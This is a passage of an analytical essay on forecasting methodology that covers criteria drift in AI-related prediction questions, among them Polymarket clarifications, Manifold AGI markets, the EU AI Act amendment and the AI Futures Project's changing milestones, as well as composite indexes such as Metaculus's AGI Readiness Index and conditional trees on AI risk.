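The simplest way to learn what an expert believes is to ask her the progress question. Nobody can score her answer reliably, but readers will know what she meant by it. titotal suggests also asking her how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would agree with her if progress really were rapid (and likewise for the other scenarios).

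An organizer who asked for the panel's hit rate and false-alarm rate could also work backwards from a verdict forecast:

*p* = (P(verdict) − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

For the expert who answered 36%, this gives (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 23%. The calculation magnifies errors in her verdict forecast, especially when she has little confidence in the panel. An error of 5 percentage points changes the result by about 7 points if the rates are 0.90 and 0.20, and by 25 points if they are 0.60 and 0.40.

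titotal says that both added questions can be scored. This is true of the verdict question, but the other one depends on whether progress was rapid, which is the disputed fact. The organizer could ask the expert in 2030 for her own view and score the matching forecast, though she could then pick the answer that made her earlier forecast look best.

| What the organizer asks or pays for | Can a reader recover the expert's own belief? |
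|---|---|
| The progress question | Yes, if she answers honestly without a score |
| The share question alone | No |
| The verdict question alone | Only if she expects the panel to make no mistakes |
| The verdict question and both error rates | Yes, approximately |
| Reciprocal scoring | Only if she expects the other group to agree with her |
| A self-resolving market | Yes, if its assumptions hold |

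The institute had already used a clearer design in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other participants would say. The organizers could score the predictions about others, and readers could still see what each group believed.

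## Criteria that change while a question is open

*Criteria drift* is a change in what counts as a positive outcome while people are still making or comparing forecasts. For example, in December 2030, LEAP's panelists will judge scenarios written in 2025. The wording will be the same, but five years of AI progress may have changed what the panelists consider "rapid".

The term comes from research on grading the output of language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a model's answers, and a study in which nine people who work with language models used it. The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Even those who graded some answers first kept refining their criteria as they saw more, and went back to change earlier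 grades. Shankar and her co-authors conclude that nobody can fully determine such criteria in advance.

Nine people are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among subject experts, lay users and a language model, but doesn't establish whether they were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to the particular answers in front of them. A resolver who reads about the first real AI pause may likewise realise what she always meant by "pause", or she may be fitting the definition to that one event. Forecasters also can't go back and revise a forecast they made last year, whereas EvalGen's users could regrade old answers.

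Suppose a question's criteria change from version A to version B between two dates. The change in the published forecast then has two parts:

*p*₂(B) − *p*₁(A) = [*p*₂(A) − *p*₁(A)] + [*p*₂(B) − *p*₂(A)].

The first bracket is the effect of news, and the second is the effect of the new definition. If a forecast rises from 20% to 45%, but forecasters would now give 25% under the old criteria, then 5 points of the rise come from news and 20 from the new definition. A platform that overwrites the old criteria never collects *p*₂(A), so its readers can't separate the two effects.

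Drift can enter a question in four ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The text | Polymarket adds a clarification to a market that is already open |
| The source | V-Dem recalculates its scores for past years |
| The judges' standards | EvalGen's users grade differently after seeing more answers |
| The institution the question refers to | The EU postpones parts of its AI Act |

### Clarifications on Polymarket

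Polymarket's blockchain records also include updates to its questions' rules. Nechepurenko found 1,570 updates across the 185,550 questions in the reconstruction described earlier, which ends in November 2025. Anyone can post an update, but according to the contract's code, users should look at those from the question's creator. Creators posted 1,549 of the updates, affecting 1,350 questions, or about 0.7%. Some updates may only spell out what the rules already implied, and the count doesn't separate these from drift.

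Nechepurenko then compared the time of each creator's update with the history of the question's requests, which are messages sent to UMA's system to get an outcome. A question gets a new request after each reset, so one update can match several requests, and the 1,549 updates produced 1,711 update-request pairs.

| When the clarification came | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3.4% |
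| After a request, before anyone proposed an outcome | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a challenge or the end of the challenge period | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the next proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After UMA's system had settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

The 83% is weak evidence that Polymarket usually changes the rules while an outcome is pending, because its newer contracts send the request when they create the question, often long before there is anything to decide. The median wait between the request and the first proposal ranged from about two days to nearly nine, depending on the version of the contract. The period "after a request, before anyone proposed an outcome" therefore covers most of a typical market's life.

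The figure shows that the rules can change after a question has opened, so a trader who read them on the first day may be relying on an old version. It doesn't show whether the event had already happened when the clarification came. The timing matters because a clarification issued after the event can decide who wins. Polymarket's clarification in the market on Strategy's bitcoin, for example, came after the company had sold. Nechepurenko couldn't identify such cases in the data because the records don't show when the deciding evidence became public.

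The timing also can't show that clarifications cause disputes or move prices. Polymarket presumably clarifies markets that are already confusing, which would attract more disputes anyway. The 77 pairs in which someone had already proposed an answer and put up a bond are more worrying than the 1,426, though they make up only 4.5% of the total. The 51 clarifications after settlement are harder to interpret, because a question can have a later request still open.

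### Manifold's AGI markets without an author

A user called RemNi created 25 markets on Manifold about whether AGI would arrive by successive dates up to 2048. The description defined AGI as able to handle a wide variety of problems "much like a human being", and to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", but it didn't include a test. RemNi then deleted the account, which left nobody to resolve the markets or say what the description meant.

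On the page for one of these markets, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator then proposed that all of RemNi's AGI markets copy another Manifold market, which requires an AI to pass a long Turing test with expert judges who are trying to expose it. Several traders objected, including one who had bet on No because they didn't think a Turing test was a good criterion. The other market's criteria were also listed as "still in draft form", so the criteria for RemNi's markets could have changed again whenever those did.

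The main alternative was the "drop-in remote worker", a term from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* for an AI that a company could use like a remote employee. But an AI could replace a programmer without learning quickly from experience, and the original description required both. Some traders didn't want any new definition, and one asked why anyone should change the criteria just because their author had left. The moderator replied that nobody wanted to change the criteria, only to define phrases such as "learns quickly" more precisely.

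The moderator disclosed heavy bets on No for the next few years and expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet. The bets made that definition tempting, so the moderator leaned towards the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias. The disclosure was useful because traders could take the bets into account. But choosing a definition because it hurts the moderator's bets isn't neutral either, since it helps traders on the other side. A moderator without a position would have been better.

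The definition hardly mattered for the 2026 market, which stood at 1.1% in November 2025, but it could matter a lot for the later ones. Suppose traders would give a market 50% under the Turing test and 20% under the remote-worker definition, and think the moderators are equally likely to choose either. The price should then be 35%, which isn't a forecast of AGI under either definition. When the moderators chose, the price would jump to 50% or fall to 20%, even if nothing had happened in AI.

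Annulling the markets, or closing them without an answer, would have avoided the choice, but one trader strongly opposed doing this to long-term markets because it takes back profits people made years earlier. In this case, an early decision by someone with no bet seems fairer than annulment, particularly for markets with two decades left to run.

### When a source revises its numbers or disappears

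The answer to a question can change when the question's source changes, even if the wording stays the same. V-Dem's yearly recalculation of past scores can cause this. An expert's new ratings provide more information about how strict that expert is, which also changes how the model converts the expert's old ratings into scores.

Suppose that, in one release, the model estimates that an expert gives a 2 when a country's true level is between 0.0 and 0.8. If she made no error and nobody else rated the country, the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.4. The next year she rates some of V-Dem's invented countries and turns out to be stricter than the model had estimated, so her 2 now means a level between 0.2 and 1.0. The estimate for the old year rises to 0.6. The answer to a question on whether that year's level was above 0.5 would change from No to Yes, although the expert hadn't changed her rating.

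The same can happen with V-Dem's published index. The first row below gives the real Liberal Democracy Index score for the United States, and the second is invented:

| Release | Score for 2025 | Score for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.57 | |
| 2027 (invented) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

A revision to 0.61 would still be within the 68% interval that V-Dem published for the 2025 score. But a question on whether the 2025 score was below 0.60 would resolve Yes with the 2026 release and No with the 2027 release. A question on whether the score rose between 2025 and 2026 would also depend on the release. The first-published scores for the two years would show a rise from 0.57 to 0.59, while the 2027 release alone would show a fall from 0.61 to 0.59.

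The right release depends on the question's purpose. The latest release is usually better for learning whether American democracy declined, because it uses more evidence and treats both years the same way. The first published number is better for predicting what newspapers will report, and it lets forecasters get their scores without waiting for revisions.

Sources can also disappear, as when FlightAware refused to let Kalshi use its data. This is a risk for questions about AI capabilities because some measurements become more expensive as AI improves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up on these measurements by 2027, because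 it has to build ever longer tasks and pay people to complete them for comparison. A question that relied on these measurements could lose its source when the answer mattered most.

### When judges change their standards

Drift in judges' standards is harder to spot because the text and the source stay the same. EvalGen recorded its users' revised grades, but most resolvers judge each case only once. The dispute over whether V-Dem's coders became harsher shows how hard such drift is to detect afterwards.

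The standard for passing a Turing test could change in this way. One trader in the Manifold discussion argued that judges who have spent years with chatbots know many more of their weaknesses than earlier judges did, so an expert panel will now reject systems that an earlier panel would have accepted. The trader also expected the trick questions that work on today's models to be useless within two years. If the trader is right, "passes an adversarial Turing test" sets a different standard each year. The AGI tests that became too easy had the opposite problem, because their standard stayed the same but no longer measured what the question writer cared about.

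A platform could check for this by mixing old transcripts in with new ones, just as a pause panel could judge the same vignettes every year.

### The EU AI Act's new dates

Questions about AI regulation often refer to a law as if it will stay the same. The EU's AI Act didn't. The European Commission proposed changes on November 19, 2025, and the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). These are the main dates:

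| Rules | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | December 2, 2026 |

The law firm Cobalt (2026) points out that the transparency duties in Article 50 still applied from August 2, 2026. But the amendment gave providers of existing systems until December 2 to meet a requirement to mark AI-generated content.

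Whether the amendment caused criteria drift depends on how a question refers to the law. A question from early 2025 might have asked whether the high-risk rules for employment and credit would apply before 2027. The postponement changed the likely answer to that question but not its criteria, and a good forecaster would have lowered her probability as the amendment advanced. According to the law firm Garrigues, the official version appeared on July 24, only days before the original deadline. If the EU had missed that deadline, the rules would have applied for at least a short time and the question could have resolved Yes.

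A question on whether a regulator will fine a company within one year of those rules applying would drift. Its window would originally have run from August 2026 to August 2027, but the same wording now refers to a window that starts 16 months later, so fines in a different period count. A question on whether a company will engage in a practice that the AI Act prohibits has a similar problem. The amendment added two prohibitions, so conduct that would have resolved the question No under the original Act could now resolve it Yes.

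A question on whether the EU would "pause" the AI Act would have led to a more familiar dispute over what counts as a pause. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. A company that sells hiring software could reasonably disagree, since the rules that matter most to it won't apply until December 2027.

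Writers can prevent most of these problems by specifying either "the AI Act as in force on the date this question opened" or "the AI Act as amended". The first wording keeps the criteria fixed, while the second lets them change with the law that companies have to follow. The question about fines should also give calendar dates for its window.

### How the AI Futures Project's milestones changed

Forecasters who publish their own predictions can change the definitions without asking a platform. The AI Futures Project, a research group, is a useful case because it explains many of its changes. It became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The group has since published several updates, and the milestone it emphasises has changed twice. The last column gives Kokotajlo's own median or nearest equivalent:

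| Update | Main milestone | What the AI must do | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | Match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Replace all of a company's coders and do as well as they would without AI | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Be valuable enough that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
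| August 2026 | Automated Coder | The same | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Be valuable enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI | 2027 |

The largest effect of a new definition came in December 2025, when the Automated Coder replaced the Superhuman Coder as the main milestone. The Automated Coder is easier to reach because it doesn't need to match a much larger and faster team. The two-part formula from earlier can be applied here because the group also published a date for the old milestone under its new model. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's researchers, the old model gave January 2027 for the Superhuman Coder and the new one gave December 2031, a delay of nearly five years. The new model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. A reader who compared only the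 main milestones would see a delay of nearly four years, because the easier definition offset about one year of the change.

This is a rough estimate. The late 2030 figure is a median across many simulations, while December 2031 comes from a single run with each parameter set to its median. A more cautious version of the old model also gave September 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, which reduces the like-for-like delay to 3.25 years. But the group explains the five-year delay entirely by modelling choices. It attributes about two years to a smaller boost from AI-assisted research, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for computing to run experiments.

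The wording of the Automated Coder definition changed in 2026, but its meaning stayed much the same. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, and hardly any of that change can be due to the definition. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept the milestone the same but added two ways to estimate when it would arrive, using evidence from AI companies' revenue and from the speedup that AI gives programmers.

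Less visibly, the August update also made the group's dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. The group acknowledged that this had been unclear before and that some of its forecasters had already made the assumption, so the effect on the dates cannot be calculated. A reader who overlooks the condition will expect the milestones too early. The heading on LEAP's AGI forecast creates a similar problem by omitting the "if".

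In November the main milestone became the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder than the Automated Coder because it must do everything an Automated Coder can and also match the best human at choosing research directions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Both forecasts are for the same milestone, so the shift of at least a year reflects a real change of opinion. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

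The changes in milestone made both large movements in the group's dates look smaller, because the group moved to an easier milestone when its forecasts were getting later and to a harder one when they were getting earlier.

Comparisons with the original 2025 forecasts need more care because the definition of Superhuman AI Researcher has changed. In April 2025, it also required matching a team 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. The group dropped that requirement in December 2025 but kept the name, so a 2027 date in the latest update refers to an easier milestone than the one defined in April 2025.

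AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for a different mistake, comparing the group's old *most likely year*, 2027, with its new *median*. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median comes later than the most likely year even if nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of roughly two and a half years. Comparing December 2030 with 2027 would suggest a delay of more than three.

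The same article mixes definitions in its history of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts. His median moves from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the first forecast is for roughly human-level AI and the second is for the "point of no return". A later entry is for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The group gives the source of each number, but joining them in one graph makes the changes in definition look like changes in his views.

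### Freezing the criteria or clarifying them

The simplest remedy is to specify the version of everything a question relies on. For V-Dem, the question writer can name the release and save a copy of the data. For definitions, Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems*, a page from the team behind the AI Forecasting Dictionary, suggests numbered names such as "AGI.d1" and "AGI.d2", with the dictionary's version included in the question. It also suggests putting a definition's thresholds in its name, so that "HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000)" would mean an AI that outperforms the median employee in 95% of occupations, with up to six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the cost. Readers could then see that HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) and HLMI(0.99, 6, 1) are different milestones, although few would understand either name without looking it up.

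A fallback source protects a question when its main source disappears, but only if both sources measure nearly the same thing. If METR stopped measuring the length of software tasks that AI can complete, a writer could switch to an index that combines many benchmarks. The question would still have an answer, but it would no longer be about task length. The writer should name the fallback before the question opens and use past data to check that it would have given the same answers as the main source.

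Dated clarifications need a rule about which forecasts they affect. Suppose a forecaster gives a question a 10% chance of resolving yes, and a later clarification makes it resolve yes because of an event that wouldn't have counted under the original text. Her Brier score changes from 0.01 to 0.81 because of an edit made after her forecast. A platform could avoid this by scoring forecasts from before the clarification against the old text and later ones against the new text. Nechepurenko recommends storing the original rules and every official update, along with their order relative to proposals and disputes. He also recommends stating whether each update changes the rules only from then on or explains what they already meant.

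Opening a new question is cleaner, and if the old one stays open for a while, forecasters can answer both at the same time. The difference between their answers then measures the effect of the new definition. Statisticians similarly calculate both versions of a price index for an overlapping period when they change its basket of goods. The AI Futures Project did this when it published dates for both coding milestones under its new model. But two questions divide people's attention, and few may bother to update the old one.

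The case for clarifying is that a frozen text can become irrelevant. If a question asked how companies would comply with the EU's high-risk rules on August 2, 2026, and its wording stayed the same, it would be about rules that didn't yet apply. When the text is vague, freezing it also leaves the resolver to choose an interpretation after the event, when everyone knows who will benefit. If Shankar and her co-authors are right that people discover their criteria by judging real cases, even careful writers will need to clarify some questions.

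A sensible rule is that the platform should open a new question if the new wording would reverse the answer in any case the old wording clearly settled. If the new wording only settles unclear cases, a dated clarification is enough. On Manifold, explaining how quickly an AI must learn would count as a clarification. Replacing the description with a Turing test would require a new question, because the answer for an AI that could imitate a person for hours but never learn from experience would change from No to Yes.

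## Replacing one contested question with several measurable ones

The answer to even a carefully clarified question depends on one set of criteria. A question writer can avoid this by asking several narrower questions about the same concept. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock advocated "clusters" of questions that give early signs of which future is approaching. Clusters ease the conflict between rigor and relevance because each question can be narrow while the cluster covers a broad subject. But someone still has to decide what the answers imply about the concept.

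### The AGI Readiness Index

In November 2024, Metaculus ran a workshop on readiness for AGI at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it arrived. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how they narrowed the list by arguing about how likely each event was, how much the questions overlapped and what readiness meant. Likelihood mattered because asking an oracle something you already know would waste a question.

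Each participant then had ten points to distribute, and this vote produced eight questions. One of the two that tied for first place concerned legislation requiring third-party audits, transparency and compliance with responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. The other concerned a public list of AI safety incidents. A question on a global treaty to share the benefits of AI was still unfinished when Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* opened.

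The index is a weighted average of the forecasts, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each question has a weight and a direction, since Yes is good news for some questions and bad news for others. A formula that fits Hickman's description is

Index = 100 × Σ *wᵢsᵢ*(2*pᵢ* − 1) / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the forecast for question *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and *sᵢ* is 1 if Yes is good and −1 if Yes is bad. A good outcome that is certain scores 100, a bad outcome that is certain scores −100, and a 50% forecast scores 0.

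The example below uses two real forecasts from June 2026, both from the Metaculus page for *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*. The third forecast and all the weights are invented.

| Question | Chance of Yes | Is Yes good? | Score | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will every frontier lab collaborate with another on safety research? | 11% | Yes | −78 | 2 | 4 |
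| Will a frontier model come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation? | 75% | No | −50 | 2 | 3 |
| Will there be a public list of incidents? | 90% | Yes | +80 | 6 | 3 |
| **Index** | | | | **+22** | **−22** |

The same forecasts would lead someone who cares most about the incident list to conclude that the world is on course to be fairly ready, and someone using the second set of weights to conclude the opposite. As long as all the weights are positive, changing them can reverse the sign of the index only if some of the three scores are positive and others are negative.

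A score near zero is also hard to interpret. It could mean that every forecast is 50%, so nobody knows how ready the world will be, or that half the good outcomes are certain and the other half are impossible. A reader needs the separate forecasts to tell the difference.

The index is meant to show how prepared the world will be *if* AGI arrives in 2030, but the collaboration question isn't conditional on that. A forecaster might think that labs would collaborate only if AGI looked imminent, and that it is unlikely to look imminent by 2030. She should then forecast a low chance of collaboration, even though she expects labs to collaborate in the case the index is about.

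The index still had eight questions in July 2026, when Metaculus listed it beside an AI Diffusion Index with 21 and Bright Line Watch's index of threats to US democracy with 40. Two other indexes that Hickman had announced, on AI for the public good and on China's capabilities, were not on the list. The readiness questions on collaboration and outside evaluations can't resolve before 2029, so only their forecasts have moved. For example, the forecast for sandman (2025), *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% the following June. With a weight of 2 out of 10, that rise would lower the index by 6 points.

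The democracy index already has resolved questions, and Metaculus has annulled some of the others. Annulling a question can change an index a great deal. If Metaculus annulled the incident-list question in the example and dropped it from the average, the index under the first weights would fall from +22 to −64 without any bad news.

### Breaking a scenario into trends

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a method that starts from scenarios. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three possible worlds in 2025 that differ in whether US-China tensions rise and whether the American AI industry booms. CSET broke each scenario into *predictors*, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable *metrics* for each predictor, such as trade between the two countries. Forecasters on CSET's website, Foretell, then predicted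 the metrics.

Page and colleagues compared each forecast with a projection from past data. They called the difference the *trend departure* and divided it by the width of the projection's 95% interval:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of interval.

Forecasters expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that shortfall by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of about 0.9 toward greater tension. Three other metrics of tension had departures of 1.1 (visas for Chinese citizens), 0.5 (American opinion of China) and 0 (Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace). The simple average of the four is 0.6. Page and colleagues showed that giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth would raise it to 0.8.

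Dividing by the interval lets researchers combine metrics in different units, such as dollars and visas, but the result measures how far a metric departs from its projection, not the level of tension. Incursions that keep rising exactly as projected score 0, even though several years of such increases could bring about the tense scenario.

Page and colleagues didn't combine the predictors into one score per scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. Their own figures show how badly it could have gone. In the table below, a positive number means that a predictor is moving in the direction the scenario requires:

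| Predictor | Tensions rise, AI industry declines | Tensions fall, AI industry booms | Tensions rise, AI industry booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Pentagon investment in AI | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial investment in AI | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Migration of skilled workers | +0.3 | −0.3 | Not used |
| Remote technology work | −5.2 | +5.2 | Not used |
| Simple average | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

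Page and colleagues considered the two scenarios with rising tensions the most likely. A simple average would have made the scenario with falling tensions look most likely, only because advertisements for remote software jobs rose sharply in the first year of the pandemic.

The forecasts of individual metrics were fairly accurate. CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* examined the first 16 metric questions to resolve and found early signs that the crowd could tell when a trend would break. On one question, the median forecast was 37,271 job postings requiring machine learning skills, and the actual number was 39,364, according to CSET Foretell. However, some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the data, as CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* acknowledges. Accurate forecasts of job postings also can't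 show that job postings are a good indicator of which scenario is coming.

Foretell joined a larger forecasting program for the US government in January 2022, according to CSET. RAND now runs its successor, which posted the question on whether Congress would substantively regulate AI.

### Conditional trees

Page and colleagues chose their predictors by judgment. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to calculate which questions are worth asking. They started from one "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

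The researchers interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After giving a probability for the ultimate question, each person suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. Most people built a path of three increasingly worrying events, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose questions for a longer survey.

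The *informativeness* of a question is the share of a person's uncertainty about the ultimate question that she expects its answer to remove. Let *U* be the ultimate event, *c* the intermediate event, and *H* the entropy formula used earlier for choosing thresholds. Then

informativeness = 1 − [P(*c*) *H*(P(*U* | *c*)) + P(not *c*) *H*(P(*U* | not *c*))] / *H*(P(*U*)).

Suppose someone thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 10%. These two events would change her mind by different amounts:

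| Event | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Extreme incident | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 6% |

The extreme incident would cause a much larger change, but it probably won't happen, and she would learn almost nothing if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues found that their interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events like this one.

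Tree questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The most informative question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the global response that follows will be one that experts consider ineffective. The most informative popular question was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, which scored 0.28%.

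The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Several tree questions reached the long survey because the same eight superforecasters had already rated them highly, while the researchers chose the others for their popularity. One person's answers can also dominate the average in such a small group. The second most informative question was whether AI systems would cut off many people from their money, the vote, the internet or other basic freedoms. Its average score was 3.6%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That superforecaster considered the event only 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

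The experts' average estimate of the extinction risk was 17%, against the superforecasters' 0.25%, and the experts learned most from different questions. Their top two were whether anyone had built an aligned AGI by 2070 and whether heavy investment in AI had coincided with neglect of safety. The first filter also worked poorly for them, since a question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

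Conditional trees need a clear ultimate question, even if it is distant. Forecasters can't use the formula to choose questions about AGI readiness unless someone first defines *U*, the step Hickman wanted to avoid. The intermediate questions can also contain contested judgments. Two of the superforecasters' five most informative questions depend on what a panel of experts will believe, so a forecaster also has to allow for the panel's mistakes.

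Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the ultimate question and four of the best indicators online in a series that runs until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues could run the first real test in 2030 by checking whether forecasters have changed their minds by as much as they predicted.

### Do the weights hide the dispute?

One objection to indexes is that people who disagree about readiness will disagree about the weights instead, while the final number makes the matter look settled. Hickman accepts that an author's weights may be entirely "vibes-based", but she hopes readers will disagree with them and suggest missing questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* makes a similar case for explicit models, which are much easier to correct than to invent. Someone who thinks the incident list deserves 3 points instead of 6 can change the number and see how the total changes.

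A later CSET study gives this reply some support. Its researchers divided 17 experts and policymakers into those who expected relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley to improve and those who didn't. The two groups clearly differed in their forecasts of public confidence in the military, big technology companies' revenue and the value of those companies' defense contracts. On all three, the forecasts of nearly 400 other people were closer to the pessimists'. With only 17 participants, these disagreements may not explain the groups' different expectations, but the groups could now argue about something specific.

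The same study found a disagreement that forecasts can't settle. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists agreed. Anyone building an index must decide whether to count a stronger industry as good news, bad news or neither. A similar dispute arose over conditional trees. In a comment on the forum summary, also titled *Conditional Trees* (Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), Will Aldred was surprised that experts would become more worried about extinction after a warning shot, because a warning shot might also push governments to act. Avital Morris, who co-wrote the study, replied that few experts had answered and that the question covered only one kind of incident. In another study, a largely overlapping group had said that escalating, deadly warning shots would make them *less* worried.

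Published weights expose these judgments only partly, because readers may not notice that a question was left out, which gives it a weight of zero. Adding up many people's points can also produce weights that nobody supports. For example, if half the participants equate readiness with good laws and the other half equate it with reliable technical safeguards, the index will weight laws and safeguards equally.

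I think the workshop's prompt causes a more serious problem. A question is worth asking an oracle if its answer is uncertain, but readiness also depends on things people already know. If every participant were sure that nobody would have a reliable way to align AGI by 2030, none of them would spend points on that question, and the index would leave out the main reason to think the world is unready. Participants could avoid this by choosing the questions first for their importance, even if some answers seem obvious.

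### Double counting and necessary conditions

Two of the readiness questions concern outside checks on AI models. A law requiring third-party audits would make a release without a third-party evaluation less likely, so a single vote in Congress could change the index through both questions.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights represent. If the law and the evaluations are both valuable parts of readiness, each deserves its own points even if they usually occur together. If they are only evidence of something else, such as how seriously a government takes AI risk, the second adds little once the first is known. The total information from two questions, *A* and *B*, is

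information from *A* + extra information from *B* once *A* is known.

The second term is zero if *B* always has the same answer as *A*. An index that gives both questions full weight would then count the same information twice.

McCaslin and colleagues dealt with overlap by asking seven superforecasters about all 16 possible combinations of answers to four questions. The superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction that would follow. They put the risk at 10.7 times their current estimate if all four worrying events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. This method allows for overlap without weights, but the work doubles with each added question. Eight questions, as in the AGI Readiness Index, would need 256 combinations.

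As in democracy indices, an average also lets good scores offset failure on a necessary part. Suppose readiness requires a reliable alignment technique, an enforceable law and secure data centers, with chances of 10%, 90% and 90%. With equal weights, the index would be

(−80 + 80 + 80) / 3 ≈ +27.

But the chance that all three conditions hold can't be higher than 10%, and would be about 8% if they were independent. A question writer can avoid assuming independence by asking forecasters directly whether all three will hold. Many of the experts' alignment questions in the conditional trees study joined conditions with "and".

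A high threshold for an average score can rule out systems with a severe weakness in one area. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score gives ten cognitive abilities equal weight, according to Mantic's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, which counts a score above 95% as AGI. A system that completely lacked one ability could score at most 90%. But a system with nine perfect scores would pass with 51% on the tenth, and that weakness might still prevent it from doing many jobs.

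### Reporting rival definitions side by side

An index works best when people agree on the parts of a concept and mainly want to follow a trend. Its publisher can check whether an index is suitable by recalculating it with each participant's own ten points as the weights. If nearly all the results have the same sign and move in the same direction, the choice of weights matters little. If they don't, the average hides a real disagreement, and several forecasts under different definitions would be more useful.

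Forecasts of AGI depend on how it is defined. Metaculus's latest medians for its weaker and harder tests are about three years apart, and the LEAP experts' date for a panel verdict is about two decades later still. An average of these dates would not be a forecast of any milestone. Someone planning for job losses needs a different date from someone tracking benchmark results, and a table with one line for each definition would serve both.

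The same approach would suit AI pauses. Suppose forecasters gave these chances for the next year:

| Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A leading company halts a training run for more than ten days over safety | 45% |
| A leading company withholds a planned release over safety | 60% |
| A leading company halts a training run for more than six months over safety | 3% |

Read separately, the forecasts show that short halts are fairly likely and long ones are not. Their average, 36%, isn't the probability of any event. Every halt of more than six months is also a halt of more than ten days, so the chance that the longest halt lasts between ten days and six months is 45% − 3% = 42%. For the same reason, if the forecast for the longer halt ever exceeded the one for the shorter halt, at least one of them would have to be wrong.

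## How resolution errors bias forecasts used in AI strategy

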